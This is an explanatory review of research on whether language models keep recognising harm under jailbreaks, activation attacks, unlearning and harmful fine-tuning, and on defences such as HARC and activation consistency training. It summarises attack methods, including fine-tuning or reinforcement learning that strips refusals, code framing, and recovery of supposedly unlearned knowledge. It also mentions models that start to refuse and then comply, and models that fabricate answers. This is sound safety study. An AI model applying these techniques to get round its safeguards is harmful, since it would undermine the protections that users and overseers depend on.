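where *Q* is the rotation between their coordinates. In the toy example, *w* is (0.8, 0.6), and a change of (−4, −3) lowers the score by 5. If *Q* is a quarter turn, the same change acts on the second model like (3, −4), and its effect is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.

With thousands of dimensions, a random rotation almost always gives a result close to this. For the change that most affects the first model, the typical size of the effect on the second, as a fraction of the first, is about

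√(2 / π*H*)

where *H* is the number of entries in the hidden state. For 4,096 entries, this is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help as to hurt.

Gupta and colleagues then attacked eight language models through the vectors that represent input words. These attacks mostly didn't increase harmful output when applied to other models with hidden states of the same size. Some of the failures may reflect weak attacks, since the attacks varied a lot in how well they worked on their original targets. The team separately made text attacks against pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100%, so writing an attack as text doesn't guarantee that it will work on other models.

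Attacks on vectors did carry over between 13 versions of one small Llama model that had received different amounts or kinds of further training. The average cosine similarity between the hidden states of any two versions was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

### What transfer implies about a shared concept of harm

The failure to carry over isn't evidence against a shared concept of harm, since the two models in the rotated example have identical concepts by construction. The same study found some evidence of this in real models, using a second similarity measure that compares how a set of texts is arranged in each model and ignores rotations. Some pairs of independently developed models scored as high as 0.99, though others scored around 0.4. The comparison used only 100 ordinary texts and didn't specifically cover harmful ones.

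The success of text attacks isn't strong evidence for a shared concept either. Two models might respond to the same wording because they represent harm similarly, or because they both learned to continue an agreeable opening. Gupta and colleagues never measured a harm signal, so any conclusion about a shared concept is an inference from behaviour.

The results help us interpret a fall in the signal. An attack on vectors that lowers the reading in only one model probably exploits that model's coordinates, which is consistent with a moved read-out, though it could also have erased the information in that model alone. When rewording a request lowers the reading in several unrelated models, the change is more likely to involve the content that all of them process. Zhao and colleagues and Chua and colleagues both found lower readings for reworded requests, but some of the models they tested may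 not have interpreted those requests as harmful.

A more direct test would be to learn the rotation between two models from harmless text and use it to translate a harm direction from one to the other. If the translated direction separated harmful from harmless requests and also changed the second model's verdict, the case for a shared concept would be much stronger.

### Hidden knowledge in unlearned models

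Researchers face a similar problem with unlearning. A lower test score could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the test no longer elicits it. Shone and Dunlap's evidence that most methods only hide knowledge comes from 23 public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity.

In the standard test, models answer 1,987 multiple-choice questions by choosing a letter, and unlearning pushed their accuracy down towards guessing. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026).

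The methods hid the knowledge in different ways. Some made certain neurons 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text, which added noise and disrupted the answer. With others, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. The second pattern resembles a harm signal that is high in the middle layers and low in the late ones. Measuring such a signal only in the late layers would suggest that the information had never been there.

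Undoing the change provided stronger evidence. According to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), two of the methods shifted the hidden states in a consistent direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing that direction raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In some models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons also brought back lost answers. Infobae reports that restoring random neurons did almost nothing, which makes it unlikely that any small repair would have worked.

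In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had reached a similar conclusion by testing what unlearned models could answer after retraining. They retrained the models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tested them on others that couldn't be worked out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网. According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, tests that use facts learned late in training may overestimate how well unlearning works. Information about harm may be similarly hard to remove, because base models already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts before safety training.

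Knowledge may be hard to remove partly because it is spread out. In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If harm information is spread out in the same way, lowering one direction would leave much of it in place.

Some results point the other way. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) proposes a method that trains a model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. The resulting models were about as uncertain as if they were guessing at random, and they refused more than 90% of the time. The method may really have removed the knowledge, but it directly trains the answer probabilities, which are only one way to measure that knowledge. Testing for the knowledge in other ways would give more convincing evidence.

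A LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, tested whether refusal was hiding biological knowledge. In the one model where the test worked, removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 98% to zero, but the knowledge did not come back. So refusal was not hiding the knowledge, though something else might have been.

Proving that information has been removed from a large model is difficult because researchers can try only a limited number of ways to read it out. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) avoids this problem by using two-layer networks trained on logical rules, which are small enough to inspect the stored knowledge directly. Knowledge that seemed erased often persisted in these networks too, although they may not be a reliable guide to language models.

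Unlearning is only partly comparable to an attack on a model's input, because unlearning changes the model's weights and the attack does not. After an attack, the model can still mark the same request as harmful in another conversation, so any erasure applies only to the hidden states of that run. The unlearning results are a reason to check first whether the read-out has moved when a harm reading falls, but they don't show that this is the usual explanation.

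## What training does to harm recognition

Training changes a model's weights, so it can alter how the model represents every later request. This makes it a more severe test than a jailbreak of how robust the model's harm recognition is. Like ordinary jailbreaks, though, training for compliance may not test the harm signal at all, because it stops driving changes once the model complies.

### Fine-tuning on harmful answers

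Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested them on harmful requests they hadn't trained on. The models began to accept these requests, but their harm score at the last token of the instruction barely changed, even with the largest training set.

The refusal direction also survived fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues recomputed it at the end of the template, as the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations on harmful requests it accepted and on ordinary harmless ones. Adding it to harmless requests still produced high refusal rates, although the effect weakened slightly as the training set grew. This is strange, because adding it should move a harmless request to roughly where the accepted harmful ones sit, and the model doesn't refuse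 those. The steering changed every token of the request, so it may push the model harder than any real prompt does. Fine-tuning seems to have kept the model's ability to refuse but made it harder to trigger. Zhao and colleagues claim this robustness only for the narrow kind of fine-tuning they tried.

Newly trained probes give similar results. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. After fine-tuning, 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test succeeded. The team trained separate probes on each model before and after fine-tuning. In the late layers, the AUC stayed above 0.97 for all three models, and the before and after curves nearly coincide.

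Tian and colleagues point out that a probe trained after the fine-tuning can't show that the original mechanism is unchanged. The two groups of requests are still linearly separable, but possibly along a different direction. When Lee and colleagues reused their old probes in a similar experiment, the ranking of requests mostly held up, but the old thresholds often failed. An AUC of 0.97 should also be compared with a baseline, since Maruyama and Pace got about 0.9 from a model with nearly random weights. Tian and colleagues trained and tested their probes on requests from the same collection, so shared vocabulary could account for much of the score.

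After fine-tuning, a model may still begin to refuse a harmful request and then comply. Tian and colleagues sorted 110 harmful requests by how likely a fine-tuned Qwen model was to open with a refusal. The probability was at least 0.9 for 32 of them, and for 22 of those the model began to refuse but then wrote harmful content. Anyone who checked only the opening words would have counted these 22 responses as refusals.

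### Asking the retrained model

Researchers can look for recognition in a model's hidden states, or they can ask the model directly. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) took the second approach with versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that had lost their refusals in different ways. Some had undergone supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers written in advance. Others had undergone reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training rewards some over others. For a third group, the researchers deleted the refusal direction from the weights, much as Arditi and colleagues had removed it from the hidden states. All of these models scored close to 5 on a scale of harmful compliance from 1 to 5.

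Kabir and Tiganj then showed the models harmful requests and asked how far each one violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. They compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of reading a reply, so a model couldn't fail just by using the wrong format. The judgments were about the same as the original models' after reinforcement learning but collapsed in both models after supervised fine-tuning. Deleting the refusal direction weakened Qwen's judgments somewhat and hardly affected Llama's.

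The surviving verdicts are weaker evidence than they look, because all the requests were harmful. A model that called every request harmful would have scored perfectly, and Orgad and colleagues' altered Llama models had tended to do that.

The collapsed verdicts are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that fine-tuning also damaged the models' other abilities. Llama's score on school maths problems fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, and its score on a coding test fell from 68.3% to zero. A model in that state might fail any question. Qwen provides better evidence because it kept most of its maths ability, scoring 74.6% compared with 83.8% before. But its score for following instructions fell from 68.9% to 24.9%, so it may have failed to follow the instruction to judge a request instead of answering it.

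The comparison between the two kinds of training is also uneven. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 100 times higher for fine-tuning. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that such differences could explain part of the damage. They also didn't repeat the training with different random seeds.

### A prompt to reflect

A verdict might survive without influencing what the model does. To test this, Kabir and Tiganj gave the models harmful requests with and without an instruction to first consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse. The table shows harmful compliance without the instruction, then with it.

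| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 → 4.1 | 4.9 → 2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.0 → 1.0 | 5.0 → 2.7 |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection works on the models trained by reinforcement learning and has a negligible effect on the fine-tuned ones. This is roughly right for Qwen but wrong for Llama. Reflection lowered compliance by 2.4 points in the fine-tuned Llama model and by 2.3 in the one trained by reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuned model ended up slightly less compliant.

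The paper's conclusion might still hold if Llama's low harmfulness score comes from its general collapse. A badly damaged model may produce muddled text when given a longer and more complicated prompt, and muddled text scores low for harmfulness. In that case, the low score isn't evidence about reflection, and only the Qwen results support the contrast between the two kinds of training.

Even the Qwen result may not show that the model recovered its judgement of harm, because the instruction mentions refusing and could make a model refuse more often whatever the request. Testing the same instruction on harmless requests would distinguish between these explanations.

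Reinforcement learning can weaken a model's recognition of harm. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used it to remove the safety behaviour of a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, then asked the model to rate the harmfulness of 100 prompts from 0 to 9. The average rating fell from 7.97 in the original model to 5.96 in the retrained one. The new average was still in the upper half of the scale, so the model's recognition of harm had weakened but not disappeared.

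Models' self-reports are even less reliable. In Kabir and Tiganj's study, the Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning was, by its own report, no more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests, while the unmodified Llama model was, by its own report, more likely to comply.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Some other results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly made the models more compliant in general. When Kabir and Tiganj trained models on a few harmful requests from a single category, such as deception or violence, compliance rose across all 16 categories they tested, to an average of about 4.6. The main exception was training on privacy violations. Harm directions differ more between categories than refusal directions do, so a change that spreads this evenly is more likely to involve refusal than recognition of particular harms.

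The models also became more willing to go along with requests that had nothing to do with harm. When asked about things that don't exist, the original Llama model made something up 16% of the time, and the retrained one 97% of the time. For Qwen, the rate rose from 61% to 99%. A little more training brought Llama's rate down to 2%, but the model still complied with most harmful requests, so training can reduce one kind of compliance without removing the other, even if both appeared together.

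### Why hidden states and verdicts can disagree

Zhao and colleagues found that a model's internal signal of harm survives fine-tuning, but Kabir and Tiganj found that its stated verdict on harm does not. Both findings can be true because the verdict also depends on what the model does between recognising harm and producing an answer.

Suppose fine-tuning leaves the harm signal unchanged but alters the later layers, so that the model's verdict depends on a quantity that is the same for harmful and harmless requests, as refusal did in the earlier toy example. A probe would still separate the requests perfectly, but the model's verdict would be no better than chance.

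The fine-tuning also differed in strength. Zhao and colleagues' training was narrow, while Kabir and Tiganj continued until compliance was close to the maximum, which greatly reduced their models' general ability. In every layer, the hidden states of their fine-tuned models differed from those of the original models, and by more than the other retrained models' did. Such training might damage the harm signal as well as the verdict.

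Kabir and Tiganj measured the gap between harmful and harmless requests in the hidden states, along the original model's refusal direction. The fine-tuned models kept much less of this gap than the models trained by reinforcement learning. Restoring the original values along this direction brought back hardly any refusals in the fine-tuned models. But the refusal direction may have moved during fine-tuning, since Zhao and colleagues got refusals from fine-tuned models with a recomputed direction.

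Fitting new harm probes to the models whose verdicts collapsed would help show whether fine-tuning erased their internal information about harm. If the probes worked on unfamiliar topics and phrasings, the models had probably kept the information but lost the ability to report it. If several kinds of probe failed, fine-tuning would have erased the information, which ordinary jailbreaks mostly don't do.

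### Protecting refusal without touching recognition

If training for compliance mostly breaks the link between recognition and refusal, a defence should be able to protect refusal without targeting recognition. Tian and colleagues' defence, SafeHold, does this while a model learns from harmful examples. It makes no reference to a harm signal, but keeps the probabilities for the first word of the reply close to the original model's and trains the model on complete refusals.

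Across five models and three tests of harmful code requests, attacks succeeded 52% of the time on the original models, 95% after undefended fine-tuning, and 23% with SafeHold. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time against a version that trained only the first word of the refusal, along with the same probabilities. This fits the earlier finding that a model can begin with a refusal and then produce harmful content.

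### Training the two signals together

Chua and colleagues trained directly on the harm and refusal signals. They had found that a successful jailbreak often leaves one of these signals high and the other low. Their method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), aims to make the two rise together, so that either one leads to a refusal.

HARC adds small trainable matrices to the model and leaves the original weights frozen. Training minimises a loss with four parts. The prompt part uses two cosines. *p*<sub>harm</sub> compares the hidden state at the last instruction token with the harm direction, and *p*<sub>refusal</sub> compares the hidden state at the end of the template with the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the loss is

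max(0, 0.5 − *p*<sub>harm</sub>) + max(0, 0.5 − *p*<sub>refusal</sub>)

Each term is zero once its reading reaches 0.5. A harmful request with readings of 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training pushes only the refusal reading up. For a harmless request, any reading above zero adds to the loss:

max(0, *p*<sub>harm</sub>) + max(0, *p*<sub>refusal</sub>)

The answer part has the same form, but it uses the team's directions for answers and applies them to the start of the reply. It is meant to catch attacks that hide the harm in the prompt but leave it detectable once the model starts to answer.

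The drift part keeps the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to the original. At each token of the reply, it measures

Σ *p*<sub>old</sub> log(*p*<sub>old</sub> / *p*<sub>new</sub>)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. This is zero if the new model gives every token the same probability as the old one. The last part is the usual training loss for predicting the text of a refusal after a harmful request. The total is

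loss = prompt + answer + 10 × drift + refusal text

HARC weights drift heavily because fine-tuning easily damages general ability. It applies the prompt and answer parts in two to four layers, chosen because harm and refusal have clearly different directions there. Training shifts the hidden states, so HARC also updates the directions every 200 steps, mixing 30% of the newly computed direction with 70% of the old one.

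The loss trains the harm and refusal readings separately, each to be high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones. Despite its name, it has no term that links the two, and Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. The evidence for the coupling is that the harm and refusal directions became much more similar in the trained layers and later ones. A more direct test would be to lower the harm signal in a trained model and check whether refusals also fall.

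### How much HARC helps

Chua and colleagues tested the method against four kinds of attack: rewriting, persuasion, nested fiction and code framing. Their "attack success rate" is an average judge score, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1, so 0.43 doesn't mean that 43% of attacks worked. The false refusals in the table are refusals of XSTest questions that sound alarming but are harmless.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, attack score | Llama-3.1-8B, false refusals | Qwen-2.5-7B, attack score | Qwen-2.5-7B, false refusals |
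|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Refusal text only | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

Most of the drop in the attack score comes from ordinary refusal training. HARC lowers the score further and produces far fewer false refusals, and this further drop depends on the harm and refusal readings. With only refusal text and the drift penalty, the average score over three of the attacks was 0.233 on Llama and 0.400 on Qwen. Adding the prompt and answer parts lowered it to 0.120 and 0.173.

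Training on both prompts and answers mattered less against attacks than the reasoning behind HARC suggests. On Llama, training on prompts alone gave the same average as the full method, 0.120, and training on answers alone gave 0.113. On Qwen, training on prompts alone did better than the full method, at 0.147. However, the full method had the fewest false refusals on both models.

The method also worked on models about ten times larger, where the average attack score fell from 0.618 to 0.064 for Llama and from 0.523 to 0.148 for Qwen. False refusals rose a little on these models instead of falling.

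After the training, persona attacks and rewritten requests gave harm and refusal readings like those of plain harmful requests. This doesn't establish that the model recognises harm better, because the loss trains these readings directly. The harm and refusal directions are also closer together now, so a high harm reading in a HARC model is partly a refusal reading and no longer an independent measure of what the model recognises.

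### Why code framing gets through

Code framing was the exception, as HARC lowered its score only from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen. The code-framed prompts still looked harmless in the models' hidden states. Training on refusal text alone made the models more vulnerable to code framing, raising the score to 0.455 on Llama and 0.505 on Qwen.

Chua and colleagues explain this by the loss, which they say pushes only weakly on hidden states with little component along the harm and refusal directions. The formula implies the opposite. For a reading below 0.5 on a harmful request, the size of the push on the hidden state *h* is

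sin *θ* / |*h*|

where *θ* is the angle between *h* and the direction. This is largest at 90°, when the hidden state has no component along the direction at all.

The training data are a more likely reason. The team checked that the training set contained none of the attack prompts used in the tests, so any protection against them had to carry over from plain harmful requests. Protection can carry over when an attacked prompt still resembles a harmful one in some way, as the persona and rewritten prompts do. Code prompts resemble harmless ones in both readings, and the harmless half of the loss trains the model to keep such readings low.

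On this account, training on code-framed requests labelled as harmful should help, and so should relying more on the answer, where the harm is easier to detect. The second idea has some support, since using the answer part alone gave the lowest code-framing score of any HARC variant on Llama, at 0.220. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers and ignores the harm signal, did better still on Llama, at 0.157, though the trained model refused nearly half of the harmless but alarming questions.

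### What undoes HARC

Someone with access to the weights can remove HARC's protection. In Chua and colleagues' own test on Llama, fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples made the model as vulnerable as it was originally. Fine-tuning undid plain refusal training about as quickly. A rival defence that alters the hidden states more broadly lasted until about 400 examples. HARC changes only a small part of the model's hidden states, which protects general ability but leaves an attacker less to reverse.

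Chua and colleagues didn't test attackers who know how HARC works, and this gap matters more than it would for most defences. An attacker facing an ordinary model has no reason to lower the harm signal, because suppressing refusal is enough. If HARC succeeds in making refusal follow the model's recognition of harm, it gives attackers a reason to lower that signal.

HARC also depends on the model still recognizing harm to some extent. If an attack erased the harm signal in both the prompt and the answer, HARC would lose what Chua and colleagues call its anchor. They leave this case as an open problem.

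### Copying the hidden states of a refused request

Activation consistency training doesn't need a harm direction. It takes a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of the same request, and trains the model to have the same hidden states for both just before it starts to reply. The loss is

Σ |*h*<sub>new</sub>(jailbreak) − *h*<sub>old</sub>(plain request)|²

summed over every layer and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, typically about six template tokens. *h*<sub>old</sub> comes from the original model, which usually refuses the plain request. The same loss on ordinary harmless instructions keeps the model's other behaviour in place.

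In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) applied this to five models that reason in writing before they answer. They compared it with training on outputs, in which the model learns to answer the jailbreak version of a request as the original model answered the plain version. To test the defences, they trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which at least one of 40 attempts succeeded.

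| Model | No defence | Trained on outputs | Trained on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% |

These are large gains against attackers that adapt, a kind of attacker HARC was not tested against. The training that produced them also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 3 to 8 percentage points, more than training on outputs did.

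The models trained on hidden states still refused at least 98% of the time when the researchers replaced their reasoning with reasoning that had led the undefended model to comply. Most of the models trained on outputs followed the planted reasoning. The Qwen3-8B model trained on hidden states refused all 82 test requests even when the researchers also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer.

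These results don't measure harm recognition. The training acts on the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal, and it copies hidden states from requests the model usually refuses. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell also found that the training had shifted the hidden states along a direction that controls refusal. Adding that direction to the original Qwen3-8B made the model refuse every jailbreak and 21% of harmless prompts, and subtracting it from the trained model cut refusals to 1%. The effect was only partial on the three models outside the Qwen family.

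A trained model must still detect something in a jailbreak that triggers refusal. This could be the harmful request. It could also be the style of the rewriting, because the harmless training examples were ordinary instructions that had not been rewritten. Success against adaptive attackers is some evidence against the second explanation, but those attackers started from examples of the same kind of rewriting used in training. Better checks would be to test the model on harmless requests rewritten in the same style, and to compare a harm probe's readings at the end of the user's text before and after training.

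The researchers didn't test attackers who can use the model's gradients. The attackers they trained looked only for prompts that produced harmful answers, so even a success rate of zero doesn't show how an attack aimed at the hidden states would affect the harm signal.

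## How to tell a robust judgement from an untested one

The harm signal survives many ordinary jailbreaks, but some targeted attacks erase it. Inferring from its survival that the model has a robust judgement of harm requires an extra, doubtful premise, as does inferring from its erasure that the model never judged anything.

### From survival to robustness

Written out, the argument from survival has two premises and a conclusion:

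1. Under ordinary jailbreaks, the harm signal stays high while the model gives a harmful answer.
2. If the signal were fragile, these jailbreaks would have lowered it.
3. Therefore, the signal is robust.

The first premise is true of suffixes and most templates, but not of persuasion or code framing. The second is flawed because attackers choose these jailbreaks only for getting an answer, so a judgement of harm that survives them hasn't been tested against an attack aimed at the judgement itself.

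A harm signal that stays high under attacks designed only to make the model comply is still some evidence of robustness. If lowering the signal were the easiest way to get an answer, attackers searching for compliance would keep finding attacks that lower it, even without trying to. When the successful attacks leave the signal high, there was probably an easier route, such as weakening the link between the signal and refusal. But this shows only that the signal is harder to lower than refusal is to bypass, which is weak evidence of robustness.

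Bayes' rule shows how little survival proves. Suppose the signal is either robust or merely untested, meaning that it would give way to an attacker who went after it, and that the two start out equally likely. Suppose also that a robust signal survives an ordinary jailbreak with probability 0.95 and an untested one with probability 0.80. These numbers are only illustrative. After one survival, the probability that the signal is robust is

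(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

The same calculation works for other observations, again with invented probabilities:

| Observation | Probability if robust | Probability if untested | Updated chance of robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives an ordinary jailbreak | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Survives a prefill, read in the prompt | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Falls under an ordinary jailbreak | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
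| Survives an attack aimed at it | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

The prefill gives no evidence about robustness, because it comes after the prompt and can't change the reading there. If the judgement falls to one attack, it would take about eight independent survivals to cancel that evidence. Ten independent survivals would raise the probability that the judgement is robust from 0.50 to 0.85, but ten templates that work in the same way are closer to one test repeated ten times.

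The assumed 5% chance that a robust signal falls may be too low. A persuasive rewrite can soften a request, and a robust judgement of harm should then fall a little too. If the chance were 15%, the probability that the signal is robust after one fall would be 0.43, not 0.20.

### Beliefs that look alike until someone pushes

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem in practice. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one condition, a prompt asserted the fact as convincingly as possible. In another, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

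On everyday tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, both prompting and training usually led the model to act on the false fact. The team then challenged the belief by telling the model to reason from first principles and by having a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the trained ones mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model of it.

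Ordinary tasks couldn't distinguish the shallow belief from the deep one because they didn't challenge either one. Ordinary jailbreaks are weak tests of the harm signal for the same reason. The comparison applies only to the logic of testing, though. The team challenged the beliefs with arguments and instructions, and a belief that withstands those might still change under an attack on the hidden states.

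### From suppression to no judgement

The argument in the other direction is:

1. An attack aimed at the model's internal states lowers the harm signal, and the answer is still harmful.
2. If the model had really judged the request harmful, the signal would have withstood the attack.
3. Therefore, the model never judged the request harmful.

Hardly any internal state would meet the second premise's standard. An attacker with access to a model's internals can disturb almost any of its states, including ones the model clearly uses, such as the one that marks a subject as singular or plural. The fact that an attacker can disturb that state is no reason to conclude that the model doesn't represent grammar.

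Interfering directly with the brain can also change human moral judgements. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region that helps people work out what others believe and intend. Volunteers then rated acts described in stories from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). In one story, a man lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she gets across unharmed.

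The volunteers received 25 minutes of stimulation before the test in one experiment and half-second bursts at the moment of judgement in the other. In both, they judged failed attempts to do harm more permissible than people did after stimulation of a nearby control site. According to MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets*, stimulating the control site left judgements nearly identical to those made with no stimulation, so the magnetic pulses alone don't explain the effect.

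The evidence is fairly thin, since Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation* reports only 8 and 12 participants. Later studies also disagree about which judgements change. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016) note in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* that stimulating this region sometimes mainly affects judgements of attempted harm and sometimes mainly those of accidental harm. Still, none of these results implies that the volunteers had never made moral judgements.

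The comparison with language models fails in several places. One is that we already know people make moral judgements, but we do not know whether models do. We can therefore use the brain study to rebut an argument that models lack moral judgement, but not to argue that they have it.

Young and colleagues recorded the volunteers' verdicts, so they know that the judgement itself changed. An attack on a model, by contrast, may lower a probe's score without changing the model's verdict, which is especially likely when the attacker has optimised the attack against that score. A magnetic coil held over the scalp is far less precise than such an attack.

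Finally, the stimulation seems to have affected one input to moral judgement, the actor's state of mind, and made people rely more on the outcome. This effect is closer to that of a jailbreak that disguises the purpose of a request than to that of an attack on the harm signal.

### Standards for calling a state a judgement

A successful probe shows that hidden states carry information about harm. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains this idea with the example of smoke, which carries information about fire. Smoke doesn't judge that there is a fire, so a judgement must involve more than carrying information.

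Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal state to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. They wrote the requirements for beliefs about what is true, but all four apply to judgements about harm with small changes.

Accuracy means getting the answer right in cases where the model should know it. Harm probes are accurate on familiar prompts but much less reliable on unfamiliar phrasing. Herrmann and Levinstein report a similar failure in truth probes. Probes trained on statements without negation were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate once the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

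A probe's accuracy alone can't identify a belief, because researchers can only score the probe on settled cases, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Probes for harm have the same problem, because clearly harmful requests are also the ones that company policies forbid and that developers train models to refuse. Disputed cases would separate these properties, but they have no agreed answer to score against.

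Coherence means that the harm reading depends on a sentence's meaning, not its wording. Persuasion and rewriting lower the harm signal, but this is evidence against coherence only if the new wording asks for the same thing. A stricter test would compare requests about causing a particular poisoning with requests about preventing it. The two sets would share most of their words, but their harm readings should be far apart.

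A signal is uniform if the same method can read it across subjects. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions differ noticeably between categories, so the harm signal is only partly uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement, since a belief stored differently for every subject would be very hard to find. Better tools could therefore reveal a uniform signal where simple probes detect only separate ones.

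Use means that the state helps determine the output as a belief would. The best evidence of use is reply inversion, in which steering along the harm direction reversed the model's stated verdict. But a model can use the state without refusing. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a deceptive model would also perform better with true beliefs. Similarly, a model could use its recognition of harm to add a warning to a harmful answer, or even to make the answer more dangerous.

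### When a low reading is an error

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets out three criteria for saying that a model represents a property. The model's hidden states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the hidden states must be capable of misrepresenting the property. The third criterion matters most for attacks, because if a hidden state can misrepresent harm, an attacker can cause it to do so.

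Harding measures the information in a single hidden state by how certain a probe is about it. If *p* is the probability that the probe gives to "harmful", its uncertainty in bits is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.98, the uncertainty is 0.14 bits. An attack that lowers *p* to 0.50 raises the uncertainty to its maximum of 1 bit, so this probe no longer gets any information from the hidden state. An attack that lowers *p* to 0.02 brings the uncertainty back to 0.14 bits, even though the probe now strongly favors the wrong answer.

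A very low harm reading may be better evidence of a judgement than a middling one. If the altered state that lowers the probe's reading also leads the model's later layers to process the request as harmless, the attack has caused a misrepresentation, which is possible only if the state represents harm. To check this, researchers could correct the reading during the attack and see whether the model starts to refuse or changes its verdict. Harding's test requires the correction to improve the output in a way that makes sense for the property being represented, so garbling the answer wouldn't count.

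Harding also sets a strict test for whether information has been lost. Uncertainty must rise for every successful probe that plausibly reads the hidden state the way the later layers do, while probes for other properties stay about the same. No one can train every such probe, so Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample. If an attack lowers the harm reading but also scrambles the topic and the grammar, it mostly shows general damage to the hidden state rather than a specific loss of information about harm.

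Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation needs its own criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein think the criterion is redundant for truth, since anything that can mark a claim as true can also mark it wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success in a narrow task. The criterion is worth keeping for the harm signal because it separates an attack that makes the model misrepresent harm from one that removes the information.

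### Judgement without action

A jailbroken model can have a high harm reading and still write the harmful answer. Whether such a reading can be a judgement of harm, rather than a record of the text's topic, depends partly on an old dispute about moral motivation.

Motivational internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being at least slightly motivated to do it. Externalists hold that such judgements usually come with motivation but don't have to. Bromwich (2013) describes how externalists appeal to everyday amoralists, people who seem to make moral judgements but feel no motivation to act on them. Psychopathic people may be examples. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, one explanation of the research findings is that they can tell right from wrong but aren't motivated enough to act on it.

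Most internalists accept that stronger desires can override moral motivation and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006). So even for them, compliance alone doesn't rule out a judgement. They would look for some remaining pull towards refusal.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a raised tendency to refuse. Chowdhury and colleagues measured a contrast at the start of the reply that shrank under roleplay but didn't vanish, which may be a trace of this tendency. But the contrast also changed direction, so what remained may have had little to do with refusal.

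A weaker version, deferred internalism, requires only that some relevantly connected judgements come with motivation. It is meant to accommodate people such as an aid worker who, after 20 years, still believes in a duty to help but no longer feels moved by it. A model would probably pass this test if its harm signal makes it refuse plain harmful requests, even if a jailbreak can make it answer, but it would fail if the signal never influenced its behaviour.

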